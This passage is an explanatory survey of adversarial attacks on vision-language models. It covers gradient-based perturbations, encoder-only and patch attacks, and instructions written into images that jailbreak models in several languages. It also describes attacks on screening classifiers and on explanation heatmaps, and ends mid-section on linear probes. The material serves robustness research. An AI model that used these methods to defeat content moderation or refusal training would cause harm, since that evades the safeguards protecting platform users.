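# Vision-language models under adversarial inputs: how they fail, how the failures are diagnosed, and whether robustness carries over to other models

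## Vision-language models, their safeguards and adversarial inputs

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text or, in robots and software agents, actions. People use these models to describe photographs, answer questions about documents and charts, and check uploaded pictures for material that breaks a platform's rules. An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately altered to make the model give a wrong or unsafe output. The alteration can be too faint for a person to notice. Much of the vocabulary comes from research on image classifiers, which began about a decade before vision-language models became common. However, a model that writes free text can fail in many more ways than one that picks a label.

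### From pixels to an answer

Much of the open research uses LLaVA, the Large Language and Vision Assistant, which has few parts, all of them public. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the model, which connects the image network of OpenAI's CLIP to the open language model Vicuna through a single trainable layer. The follow-up, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), introduced LLaVA-1.5, which replaces that layer with a two-layer network and takes images of 336 by 336 pixels.

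Suppose a user gives LLaVA-1.5 a photograph of a street and asks, "Is anyone on the crossing?" The model receives the photograph as a grid of pixels with three colour values each, 338,688 numbers in all. The vision encoder cuts the grid into square patches, 14 pixels on a side, and turns each patch into a vector, its embedding. *Imp* (2024), a paper on small models for phones, gives the count as 24 rows of 24, or 576 vectors. A stack of transformer layers then updates each patch vector with information from the others, so a change to the pixels in one corner can alter the vectors for patches elsewhere. Vo (2026), in the textbook *From Pixels to Prompts*, describes the output as capturing both local detail and global structure.

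The connector converts each of the encoder's vectors into a vector of the same length as a word embedding, so that the language model can process it. In the original LLaVA this step was one matrix multiplication, H = WZ, where Z holds the encoder's output, W is the trained matrix and H holds the "visual tokens". The visual tokens then join the embeddings of the words in the question. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) summarises the design of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 VL models, in which patch vectors enter the language model's context like the embedding of any other token. The language model then applies the same arithmetic to image patches and words.

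The language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For an image x, a question q and an answer y made of tokens y₁ to y_T, it assigns the probability

$$p(y \mid x, q) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, q),$$

so each token depends on the image, the question and everything already written. If "Yes" has probability 0.8 as the first token and "No" has 0.15, the model will usually write "Yes". An attacker who prefers "No" needs pixel changes that move those two numbers past each other.

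LLaVA's developers trained it in two stages. They first adjusted only the connector, using about 595,000 captioned images, and then adjusted both the connector and the language model, using 158,000 examples of conversation, description and reasoning. They kept the vision encoder's weights fixed throughout, so LLaVA inherits any weakness that CLIP's encoder already had. Encoder weaknesses carry over less exactly to the Qwen 2.5 VL models, because their developers trained all three parts together after an initial stage for the encoder.

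The three-part design of encoder, connector and language model is still in use. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a version with two changes that matter for tracing a perturbation. The connector merges each two-by-two block of visual features into one token, and features from several encoder layers enter several layers of the language model directly. In October 2026 a pre-trained encoder was still the dominant choice, according to Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*. They studied two exceptions, Google's Gemma-4 12B and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling-Small, which feed pixel patches to the language model after only light processing. An encoding stage seems to form during training even in these models. In Gemma-4 12B, the vectors for an image hardly changed with the accompanying caption until layer 12 of 48.

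### How CLIP learns to match images and captions

CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a vector and one that does the same for a text. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained them together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP measures how well an image and a text match by the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

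Training proceeds in batches of N pairs. For each batch the two networks produce N image vectors and N text vectors, and the procedure computes all N × N cosine similarities and multiplies them by a learned scale factor. Write s_ij for the scaled similarity of image i and caption j. The loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right].$$

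The first term is small when image i is closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch, and the second is small when caption i is closer to its own image than to the other images. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each batch contains more than a billion wrong pairings.

CLIP's trained pair of networks can classify images without further training. The user writes a sentence for each candidate class ("This is a photo of a cat"), and CLIP predicts the class whose sentence is most similar to the image. Papers on this use, such as Fu's *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026), often call CLIP itself a vision-language model. But CLIP on its own writes no text, and its failures as a classifier are only indirect evidence about a model such as LLaVA. CLIP's training loss also compares one vector per image with one per caption, whereas LLaVA takes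 the whole grid of patch vectors. A perturbation that moves CLIP's image vector towards a wrong caption may therefore not move LLaVA's answer the same way.

CLIP-type encoders are the most common choice for vision-language models, which the survey *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025) attributes to their existing alignment with language. Starting with a ready-made encoder and language model also let LLaVA-1.5's developers finish the remaining training in about a day on eight graphics processors. Many newer models use SigLIP, a variant that scores each image-text pair separately instead of comparing pairs across the full batch.

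To separate the benefit of captions from that of data quantity, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained CLIP and DINO, a method that learns from images alone, on the same 10 million images with the same architecture. Inside LLaVA-1.5, the two encoders performed about equally on most tasks, but CLIP was better at reading text in images, with 47.5% accuracy against 40.0% for DINO. Ten million images is small by current standards, and the gap could be different at full scale. Still, CLIP's sensitivity to written words is relevant to adversarial inputs because an attacker can add text to an image.

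### Where safeguards sit

Developers can place a safeguard at several points along this path. One is the language model, which they can fine-tune to refuse harmful requests by training it on examples of such refusals. These trained refusals have no separate component. They depend on the same weights and computation as every other answer, and an image feeds into that computation.

A screening classifier is a separate model that judges whether an input or output is unsafe. Meta's classifier in *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (2024) can check the user's text and image before the main model runs, or check the reply afterwards. It is also a language model, and it writes its verdict as text, labelling the content safe or unsafe and listing any categories violated. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) lists its successor, Llama Guard 4, as a guard model, along with ETRI's SafeQwen2.5-VL. SafeQwen2.5-VL has a small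 built-in classifier that checks the image against 20 categories of unsafe content while the model answers the question. Like the main model, any classifier that accepts images has to turn them into vectors, which gives an attacker a second target.

Another kind of monitor reads activations, the numbers that a model's layers compute as it produces an answer. In a transformer, these accumulate in the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads and adds to. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one property from these vectors, such as whether a request is harmful. Even when a probe can detect a property, the model may not use it in its answer. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case with a model that reads book covers, in which a separate decoder could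 reconstruct a legible title from the visual tokens but the language model still got the question wrong.

Ablation tests more directly whether a model uses part of its internal activity, by removing that part and checking whether the output changes. Activation patching instead replaces it with activity from another input or run. Harwath and colleagues used activation patching to show that their two models could process image, sound and text separately through the early layers before combining them, without losing accuracy on questions that needed all three.

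In some applications the vision-language model is itself the safety device. *Advancing Content Moderation* (2024) tests versions of Llama Guard as detectors of hate speech, sexual content and violence. *SafeVision* (2025) includes among its baselines LLaVAGuard, an image filter derived from LLaVA-1.5, so the path from street photograph to answer describes a content filter about as well as a chatbot. Similarly, in hazard detection, the model checks camera images for smoke, or for a person in the path of a vehicle, and raises an alarm. In these uses an ordinary misdescription is the safety failure, and there is no refusal for an attacker to break. In moderation, the attacker may well be the person whose upload is under review.

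### Goal, access and limit

A proper description of an adversarial input must include the attacker's goal, what the attacker can access and how much the attacker may change.

An untargeted attack on the street photograph succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model produces an output the attacker chose in advance, such as "The crossing is empty." *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) expresses both goals in terms of the improbability of a given answer. The untargeted attacker raises it for the correct answer, and the targeted attacker lowers it for the chosen one. A visual jailbreak combines an altered image with a harmful request, and its target is usually a class of outputs, such as toxic text, rather than one exact sentence.

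In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which indicate how to change each pixel. A black-box attacker has neither, but can query the model and observe its answers, or compute the perturbation on an open surrogate model and hope it transfers. Papers use these terms differently. The "black-box" setting of Malik and colleagues gives the attacker the architecture, weights and gradients, and withholds only the transformations that the user applies to the image at inference as a defence. By the usual definition, this is a white-box attack by someone unaware of the defence. A defence's good results in this setting are therefore weak evidence that it would withstand an adaptive attack, whose designer knows the defence in full.

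The most common limit is the perturbation budget, ε. If δ is the change to the image, the attacker must satisfy

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

which means that no single colour value may move by more than ε. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 allows four steps up or down, about 1.6% of the range. That is little for one pixel, but the attacker may use it on all 338,688 values at once and choose each direction separately. Malik and colleagues regard this continuous space with its very many dimensions as far easier to manipulate than text, where an attacker has to swap one discrete token for another.

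Other attacks are not bounded by ε. A visible patch, such as a printed sticker, can change the area it covers without restriction but leaves the rest of the picture alone, so its size and position limit the attack instead. A simpler attack places text in the scene, such as a sign or label with a false description or an instruction, and the attacker needs no gradients to make it. Models that read documents well may be more vulnerable to this attack because it relies on the model reading the text. A defence against faint perturbations may do nothing against patches or text.

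### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right after an attack alters each input within a stated limit. Fu compares the two for CLIP as a classifier, using projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard gradient-based search for a harmful perturbation, with a limit of 1/255. Accuracy fell from 87.4% to 1.0% on photographs of pets, and from 85.7% to 14.7% on Caltech101, a set of general objects. Such figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy at that limit, because a stronger search can find failures that a weaker one missed. Captions have no single right answer, so researchers instead measure how much an attack lowers the score for agreement with human captions.

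Attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attack reaches its stated goal, as scored by a stated judge. It also depends on which trials are counted. Among the photographs that CLIP classified correctly before the attack, the untargeted success rate is about 98.9% for Fu's pets and about 82.8% for the general objects, assuming that the attack never turned a wrong prediction into a right one. Counting every photograph, with CLIP's own mistakes as successes, gives 99.0% and 85.3%.

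The goal and the judge usually make more difference than that. In a hypothetical attack on 100 street photographs, the model misdescribes 90, says in 30 cases that the crossing is empty, and repeats the attacker's sentence word for word in 12. The success rate is 90%, 30% or 12%, depending on the goal and on how strictly the judge compares texts. The judge can be a person, another language model or a simple rule. *SafeVision*, for example, uses keyword matching to extract the verdicts of its baseline models. A keyword rule that recognises refusals only by the words "I cannot" will count a refusal in other words as a jailbreak.

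The rate has no fixed meaning without a budget. At ε = 255/255, the attacker can replace the street photograph with a picture of an empty road, and the model would then be correct to answer that nobody is on the crossing.

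## How a small change to an image changes the answer

An attacker who has a model's weights can search for a harmful perturbation with the same mathematics that developers use in training. Developers compute how the loss changes with each weight, then adjust the weights. The attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes how the loss changes with each colour value in the image, and adjusts those values.

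### Untargeted and targeted objectives

For an image x, a question q and an answer y of T tokens, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the answer:

$$L(x,q,y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t},x,q).$$

If LLaVA-1.5 gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8 when asked whether anyone is on the crossing, the loss for "Yes" is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. If the probability were 0.1, the loss would be about 2.30.

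An untargeted attacker looks for the perturbation δ that makes the correct answer as improbable as the budget allows:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,q,\,y).$$

A targeted attacker picks an answer y\*, such as "The crossing is empty.", and makes it as probable as possible:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,q,\,y^{*}).$$

The untargeted objective does not specify what the model should write instead. The model may write "No", describe a beach, or rephrase the original answer, so researchers score the text afterwards instead of relying on the loss. The targeted objective is harder to meet because every token of the chosen sentence has to be likely after the tokens before it. If each of five tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole sentence has a probability of only 0.59. Malik and colleagues allowed 100 steps for their untargeted attacks and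 10,000 for their targeted ones. *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* describes a targeted attack that adds momentum terms to the gradient steps, and claims that a faint perturbation can control each output token.

*VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) examines universal attacks, which use one perturbation for many images and often have reported success rates of 60–80%. It argues that these rates combine two outcomes, a change in the output and the appearance of the content that the attacker wanted. Someone who wants to plant an instruction in a model's answer needs the second outcome, and the combined rate doesn't show how often it happened.

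A universal attack optimises the average loss over many images and questions. *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (Fang, Fang and Wang, 2026) minimises such an average for a chosen target text, but it perturbs the embedding of the question along with the image. Its results are therefore weak evidence about what changing the image alone can do.

### Projected gradient descent

Neither objective has a formula for its solution, so attackers search step by step, usually with PGD. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in training, works back from the loss through the language model, the connector and the vision encoder to the pixels. It yields one number per colour value, and the sign of that number shows whether raising the value would raise or lower the loss. The untargeted update is

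$$\delta_{k+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\!\left(\delta_k + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_\delta L(x+\delta_k,q,y)\right),$$

where α is the step size. A targeted attacker uses y\* in place of y and subtracts the step. The projection Π_ε brings the perturbation back inside the budget. As Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Robustness Evaluation Framework for Vision-Language Models*, write it out, this amounts to clipping each entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε.

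Suppose α is 1/255, ε is 4/255 and a colour value starts at 120. If each step raises the value, four steps take it to 124. A fifth would take it to 125, but the projection returns it to 124. If the gradient later changes sign, the value starts to fall. The attacker also has to keep every value between 0 and 255, so one that starts at 254 can rise by only one step.

The update uses only the sign of the gradient because the limit on change applies to each pixel value separately. For small changes, the most effective attack therefore moves every value as far as the limit allows in the direction that helps the attack, even if that value contributes little.

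Attackers usually start from a random perturbation inside the budget and repeat the update tens or hundreds of times. Auto-PGD, the version that Malik and colleagues used, adjusts the step size based on the search's progress. An attacker without access to gradients can estimate them. Fang and colleagues do this by adding random noise to the image and using the change in loss to choose the next step. But computing that loss requires the probability of the target text, and their threat model rules out access to the model's confidence scores, which affects any claim about closed models.

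### Attacking the encoder alone

A second route to a wrong answer does without the language model. The attacker takes another photograph, say of an empty street, and perturbs the first until the vision encoder produces similar vectors for both. With φ_i(x) for the vector of patch i and x′ for the empty street, one version of the objective is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \sum_i \left\|\varphi_i(x+\delta)-\varphi_i(x')\right\|_2^2.$$

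PGD works here too, with this distance in place of the loss. In LLaVA, the language model receives information about the image only through these vectors. If they matched exactly, the model would give each possible answer the same probability for both photographs, whatever the question. In practice the match is only approximate, so the attacker cannot be sure that the remaining difference won't affect the answer. Matching is harder in Qwen3-VL because its language model receives features from several encoder layers, and the attacker has to imitate the empty street at each of them.

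The untargeted version needs no second photograph. In *VEAttack*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) lower the cosine similarity between the encoder's patch vectors for the original and the perturbed image. They present this as an alternative that needs less computation than attacks on the full model, which require gradients through every component and a correct answer for each task. They also found that attacking CLIP's class token, from which CLIP computes its single vector for the image, has less effect on the patch vectors that LLaVA uses.

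Other attacks use a surrogate model's embeddings. Ramesh Babu and colleagues trained a surrogate that turns an image and a question into a joint vector close to the vector of the correct answer. Their attack pushes the two vectors apart by changing the image by at most 8/255 and rewording the question. They count it as successful if a different model changes its answer. Because they alter both inputs, the image's share of the effect is hard to isolate. Hu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *XSPA*, compute the perturbation on CLIP and then test the altered image on captioning and question-answering models.

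Targeting the embedding gives the attacker less control over the answer. The attacker can make an image's embedding resemble that of a photograph of an empty street, but can't directly make the model output the exact sentence "The crossing is empty." But the perturbation doesn't depend on the user's question, and the attacker needs only the weights of the encoder, which is often a public model that many systems share.

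### A worked example with 150,528 inputs

Why should a change too faint to notice have any effect? Part of the answer is the number of inputs, and a linear score shows the arithmetic. Take an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, 150,528 inputs in all, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Let the score be a weighted sum of the inputs,

$$s(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i,\qquad n = 150{,}528,$$

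with every weight equal to 0.001 or −0.001. The budget is 4/255, or about 0.0157.

A single input can move the score by at most 0.0000157. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can make every input push the same way, and the contributions add up:

$$\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| = 0.0157 \times 0.001 \times 150{,}528 \approx 2.36.$$

Now let a coin toss decide the direction of each change, with the size unchanged. About half the contributions push up and half push down, and most of them cancel. The typical size of what remains, measured by the standard deviation, grows with the square root of the number of inputs:

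$$\varepsilon \times 0.001 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.006.$$

The aligned change has about 388 (√150,528) times the effect of the random one, even though both alter every colour value by the same amount.

In the street example, the score can be treated as the natural logarithm of the probability of "Yes" divided by the probability of "No". The model starts with 0.8 for "Yes" and 0.15 for "No", so the score is ln(0.8/0.15), or 1.67. The aligned change lowers the score by 2.36, to −0.69. If the two probabilities still add up to 0.95, "Yes" falls to 0.32 and "No" rises to 0.63. The typical random change takes "Yes" from 0.800 to 0.799. The aligned change would reverse the answer even with a budget of 3/255.

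Good performance on noisy photographs is therefore poor evidence of robustness to an attacker. To match the aligned change in this example, random noise would have to shift each colour value by about 1,550 steps, but the scale has only 255. More inputs also help the attacker. At LLaVA-1.5's resolution, with 338,688 inputs and weights of the same size, the aligned change would be 5.31 and the random one 0.009.

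### What the linear picture leaves out

The weights in the example all have the same size, but those in a real model may not. A small perturbation can change the output more when the sum of the weights' absolute values is larger, and that sum depends on training as well as on the number of pixels. Encoders trained to resist perturbations lose far less accuracy than standard encoders at the same perturbation budget and resolution, so image size alone cannot explain the vulnerability.

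In a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so one step is enough to find the most effective perturbation. In a vision-language model the gradient changes with the image, because each layer applies nonlinear functions and attention redistributes weight among the patches. A direction that helps the attack at the first step may be useless at the twentieth, so PGD recomputes the gradient at every step. It can still get stuck at a perturbation that small steps cannot improve, even when a much more effective one exists elsewhere within the budget.

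The linear model does not account for the effect of noise. In that model, adding random noise to an image that already carries the aligned perturbation would typically change the score by another 0.006 and leave the attack intact. But when Malik and colleagues added noise to perturbed images before LLaVA processed them, LLaVA recovered much of its performance. They also found that the noise moved the features of perturbed images much further than those of clean ones. They suggest that the perturbation pushes the image into a fragile region of the encoder's feature space. A linear score has no such regions. The recovery does not hold against an attacker who knows the full defence, so it is better evidence of how these perturbations work than of safety.

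The example also has a single score, whereas an attacker who wants a particular sentence has to make the model choose the intended token at every step. The same perturbation can cause several errors in a free-form answer, such as leaving out one object and inventing another.

### Where the damage arises

Malik and colleagues measured the effect of untargeted white-box attacks on LLaVA-1.5 with its ordinary CLIP encoder, using 500 random images from each of six datasets. They scored captions with CIDEr, which measures the overlap in phrases between a caption and human captions, giving more weight to distinctive phrases. The other scores are percentages of correct answers.

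| Test | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 8/255, stronger search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions (CIDEr) | 121.30 | 12.86 | 6.34 | 1.63 |
| Flickr30k captions (CIDEr) | 79.37 | 6.29 | 3.77 | 0.54 |
| VQAv2, general questions | 75.46 | 28.40 | 26.34 | 0 |
| OKVQA, outside knowledge | 56.32 | 11.72 | 8.12 | 0 |
| VizWiz, photographs by blind people | 43.55 | 9.83 | 8.94 | 0 |
| TextVQA, text in the picture | 42.86 | 6.20 | 6.52 | 0 |

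At a perturbation limit of 4/255, the average captioning score fell from 100.34 to 9.58, and average question-answering accuracy fell from 54.55% to 14.04%. Doubling the limit lowered the results only a little further, because most of the drop had already occurred.

The last column shows how much the measured accuracy depends on the attack's search. The stronger attack has the same budget of 8/255, but it uses several reference answers and then retries, at higher numerical precision, the images that the first round failed to break. It lowered VQAv2 accuracy from 26.34% to zero. The search was also imperfect in the TextVQA row, where accuracy was slightly higher at 8/255 than at 4/255. A perfect search could not produce that result, because the larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does.

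In the targeted tests, the success rate against the same model approached 100%. Those tests covered only 25 COCO images with three target captions each, and the attacker had all the weights. They show that an attacker can steer LLaVA to a chosen caption under these conditions, but they are too few to rank targets by difficulty.

Malik and colleagues conclude that the damage occurs mainly through the vision encoder. In one sense this must be true, because LLaVA has no other path from the pixels to the language model. It is unclear whether the encoder's output is already wrong or only slightly off in a way that the language model then amplifies. Malik and colleagues compared the vectors for clean and perturbed images after the connector, just before the language model. The cosine similarity averaged 0.53 and rose to 0.71 as they added noise. In their most robust model it was about 0.95. A similarity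 of 0.53 indicates a large displacement, which suggests that much of the harm occurs before the language model.

This does not settle whether damage to the encoder's output causes the wrong answers, because the attacker computed these perturbations through the whole model and could have exploited weaknesses in the language model too. Cosine similarity also measures only how far the vectors moved, not which information about the scene they lost. The encoder-only attack of Mei and colleagues is more direct evidence. Its search does not use the language model, so it shows that damaging the encoder's output can be enough to change the answer. Experiments inside the model are needed to find out whether ordinary attacks on the full model work the same way.

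### One perturbed image, several languages

If a perturbation corrupts the description of the scene that reaches the language model, it should do harm whatever the user asks. *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies* (2024) raised an early form of this idea by asking whether a single perturbed image can mislead a model under many different prompts. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, extended the question across languages. They machine-translated existing tests into 12 languages and had native or proficient speakers check the translations.

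Their pixel attacks covered two open models that combine a CLIP encoder with a LLaVA-style design: PALO, tested in ten languages, and Parrot, tested in six. They perturbed 500 images from COCO and 500 from Flickr30k to make the correct caption in one language as unlikely as possible, using 100 steps of Auto-PGD at 8/255. They then asked the model to caption each perturbed image in each of the other languages. GPT-4.1 Nano compared the model's caption with a human reference in the same language.

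An image optimised in any one language also worsened the captions in all the others. Attacks in Bengali, for which the models had less training data, carried over to English and French. The pattern held for longer answers on LLaVA-Bench, a set of 24 images with 60 questions.

The language of the attack still mattered. When the researchers scored English captions with CIDEr, attacks optimised in English did the most harm, attacks in Chinese also did considerable harm, and attacks in languages with less training data did less. On the longer answers, PALO was about equally vulnerable to attacks from all its languages. Parrot was most vulnerable to attacks in English and Chinese, and its answers in those two languages also got worse by the most.

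Malik and colleagues attribute the transfer to a representation of images that the languages share. This seems likely, and some transfer is unsurprising because PALO's encoder processes the picture without the question, so its output is the same whether the question is in Urdu or English. If that output no longer contains information about the street, asking in another language cannot recover it. But the language model may also share much of its later processing between languages, and a perturbation that exploits this would transfer too. Malik and colleagues did not test the encoder, connector and language model separately. The differences between source languages suggest that the language model has some influence on which perturbation the search finds.

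The evidence is narrower than "12 languages" suggests. Both models were trained on their other languages late, through instruction tuning on multilingual data. Qwen3-VL had multilingual data throughout its training, but the researchers included it only in their safety tests and ran no pixel attacks on it. They also ran jailbreak attacks on the other two models, starting from a noise image and setting no limit on how much it could change. Both models produced unsafe text in every language tested, including Urdu and Bengali for PALO. But each attack was in the same language as its test prompts, so these trials are not evidence of transfer between languages, although the paper includes them in its general conclusion about transfer.

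### Patches and text in the picture

An attacker can optimise a visible patch with the same losses and gradients as a faint perturbation. Only the projection changes, setting δ to zero outside the patch and allowing any valid colour inside it. In the linear example, suppose the original image is mid-grey, so that each value can move by 0.5 in either direction. A patch of 40 by 40 pixels has 4,800 colour values and can move the score by 4,800 × 0.5 × 0.001, or 2.4. The patch covers only 3.2% of the image but has about the same effect as the faint perturbation over the whole image. A limit of 4/255 per value would exclude the patch, and a limit on area would exclude the faint perturbation. The attack by Hu and colleagues uses a perturbation that is meant to be imperceptible, like the faint one, but stays within a thin X-shaped region, like a patch.

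An attacker can mislead the model without computing gradients by adding text to the image, because the model can read. If someone adds a sign reading "This crossing is closed" to the street photograph, the encoder represents the words much as it would on a real sign, and the language model treats them as information about the scene or even as an instruction. A blurred or garbled sign should have little effect, whereas a PGD perturbation doesn't depend on readable text.

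The 12-language study tested PALO and Parrot on both pixel perturbations and written instructions. For the written instructions, Malik and colleagues wrote harmful requests into pictures and asked the models, in harmless terms, to follow them. With English text, the share of unsafe answers reached 35% for PALO and 39% for Parrot. With Bengali, Hindi or Urdu text, PALO's share was between 0% and 4%. The written instructions mostly failed in scripts that the models could not read, whereas the pixel perturbations had carried over between languages.

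Refusals of the non-English text were also close to zero, and the models tended to invent a scene or produce incoherent text, so the low figures are no sign of better safety training. Malik and colleagues call this "safety-by-failure". Their scoring rules contribute to the low figures, since they told the judge to count gibberish as safe. In a further test, they asked the harmless question in English and left the picture's text in the other language. The share of unsafe answers rose in several languages. This supports their reading, because the attack became more effective when the models understood the question better.

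Qwen3-VL gave unsafe answers to 5–16% of the written requests, depending on the languages of the question and the picture, without the sharp drop for non-English scripts. It refused 4–21% of them. The researchers take this as genuine safety across languages, but the evidence is only partly convincing, because at least 63% of the answers for every language combination were neither refusals nor unsafe, and some of those may again be failures to understand. The results do show that poor reading ability is unreliable protection. When the harmful request was typed as ordinary text, PALO had looked safest in Urdu and Bengali, with 4% and 6% unsafe answers. Bengali was the worst language for Qwen3-VL, with 16% unsafe answers against 3% for English.

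## What attention maps, probes and sparse features show, and when they mislead

Similarity scores do not show what information a perturbed image's vectors still carry. Suppose a perturbation makes LLaVA answer "No" to the question about the crossing. The encoder's output may no longer contain information about the pedestrian, or the language model may fail to use that information. Observational tools help to tell these cases apart. They read attention weights or activations from an ordinary run without changing the model, so they can show that an internal pattern accompanies a wrong answer but not that the pattern causes the error.

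### Attention and attribution maps

In each transformer layer, attention lets a token take in information from other tokens in weighted proportions. The weight that token i places on token j is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}},$$

where q and k are vectors of length d that the layer computes from the tokens. An attention map shows the weights from one token of the answer to all the visual tokens, laid out on the grid of patches. *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently* (2026) treats a higher weight as a greater contribution from the image. For the failed street photograph, the map can show how much weight the model placed on the pedestrian's patches when it wrote "No".

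An attention map does not show what information the model took from the patches it attended to. If an adversarial perturbation has replaced a pedestrian's features with those of empty tarmac, the model can attend strongly to the right patches and still receive the wrong information. The encoder also mixes information between patches, so a patch's position is only a rough guide to where in the image its information came from. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the dispute over whether attention can explain a model's output back to papers from 2019.

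Attention maps can also change a lot for harmless reasons. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) cut two overlapping crops from each of 1,000 images, one patch apart, so the shared area was identical pixel for pixel. They compared where CLIP's class token attended within that area using earth mover's distance, the average distance attention has to move to turn one map into the other. In the CLIP encoder that LLaVA-1.5 uses, the distance was about 1.5 patch widths for ordinary patches and 5.2 for "outlier tokens", a few patches with unusually long vectors that draw strong attention and seem to gather information about the whole image. Anyone who compares maps before and after an attack needs a control like this one, or random noise within the same budget, to tell how much of the difference the attack caused.

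Attribution methods estimate how much each pixel or patch contributed to the output. Integrated gradients, for example, averages the gradient over a series of images between a blank picture and the real one, then multiplies that average by the difference between the two. If the model answered "No", the result would show which patches pushed it towards that answer. But the estimate can miss parts of the image that matter more. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that removing an average of 33 visual tokens on and beside an object impaired the model's ability to identify it more than removing 40 tokens chosen by integrated gradients.

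### Moving the heatmap and keeping the label

An attacker may want to corrupt the explanation itself. Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, attacked a common heatmap for CLIP, which shows the cosine similarity between each patch's embedding and the embedding of a text. Their attack, X-Shift, looks for a perturbation that keeps the predicted label, such as "bench", and moves the heatmap towards an unrelated concept, such as "ground". With s_i for the similarity of patch i to the attacker's text, its main term is

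$$L_{\text{map}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i\in \text{top }K} s_i + \frac{\alpha}{P-K}\sum_{i\notin \text{top }K} s_i,$$

where P is the number of patches and α sets the weight of the second part. Minimising it raises the similarity of the K highest-scoring patches and lowers that of the rest. Other terms keep the original label probable, make the attacker's concept outscore other labels in each patch, and sharpen the heatmap. Babadi and Karimipour call the attack grey-box, but it needs gradients, so by the usual definition it is white-box.

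The tests covered three CLIP models on ImageNet, COCO and Flickr30k. Each map's score is the number of patches that ranked among the highest both before and after the attack, divided by the number that did so at either point. An unchanged map scores 1. The scores were 0.45–0.55 on ImageNet, 0.56–0.61 on COCO and 0.73–0.87 on Flickr30k. A score of 0.45 means that about 62% of the top patches remained top patches after the attack, and 0.87 means that about 93% did. The claim that an attacker can manipulate explanations arbitrarily therefore goes further than these scores support. Transfer between the CLIP models was uneven. Perturbations computed on ViT-B/32 lowered the score to 0.63 on the larger ViT-L/14, but those computed on ViT-L/14 lowered it only to 0.86 on ViT-B/32.

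The evidence that the label stayed the same is also weaker than it looks. In the main tests, Babadi and Karimipour report that no label's probability changed by more than 0.004. But in a separate comparison, a one-step gradient attack changed the predicted label without shifting any probability by more than about 0.0015, so a small shift doesn't rule out a changed label. This may be because the published loss omits CLIP's learned scale factor, without which the probabilities of many labels are almost equal.

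That comparison did check the label directly, for one COCO case on each of two models. X-Shift kept the label with a budget of 4/255 and gave heatmap scores of 0.23 and 0.50. PGD with a budget of 128/255 moved the heatmaps further, to between 0.06 and 0.18, but changed the label each time. X-Shift is therefore distinctive for keeping the label, not for the size of the shift. It is unclear how much of the shift comes from the term designed to produce it. The score was 0.79 with all the terms, 0.82 with the heatmap term alone and 0.72 without that term, so the map moved most when the heatmap term was left out. The accompanying text describes the opposite pattern.

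CLIP predicts the label from its class token, but this heatmap uses the patch embeddings. The heatmap therefore doesn't show how CLIP calculated the label, which makes it less surprising that the two can fail to match. Any explanation computed from quantities that don't affect the output has the same weakness. In response, Babadi and Karimipour call for explanation tools designed for models that combine images and text, and for tests of whether explanations stay faithful under attack.

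### What a linear probe can detect

A linear probe tests whether a property is present in a model's activations. Researchers collect the vector h that a layer produces for each of many images, label the images (1 for a pedestrian, 0 for none), and fit

$$p(h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

by choosing the weights w and offset b that minimise

$$L_{\text{probe}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[z_n\log p(h_n) + (1-z_n)\log(1-p(h_n))\right],$$

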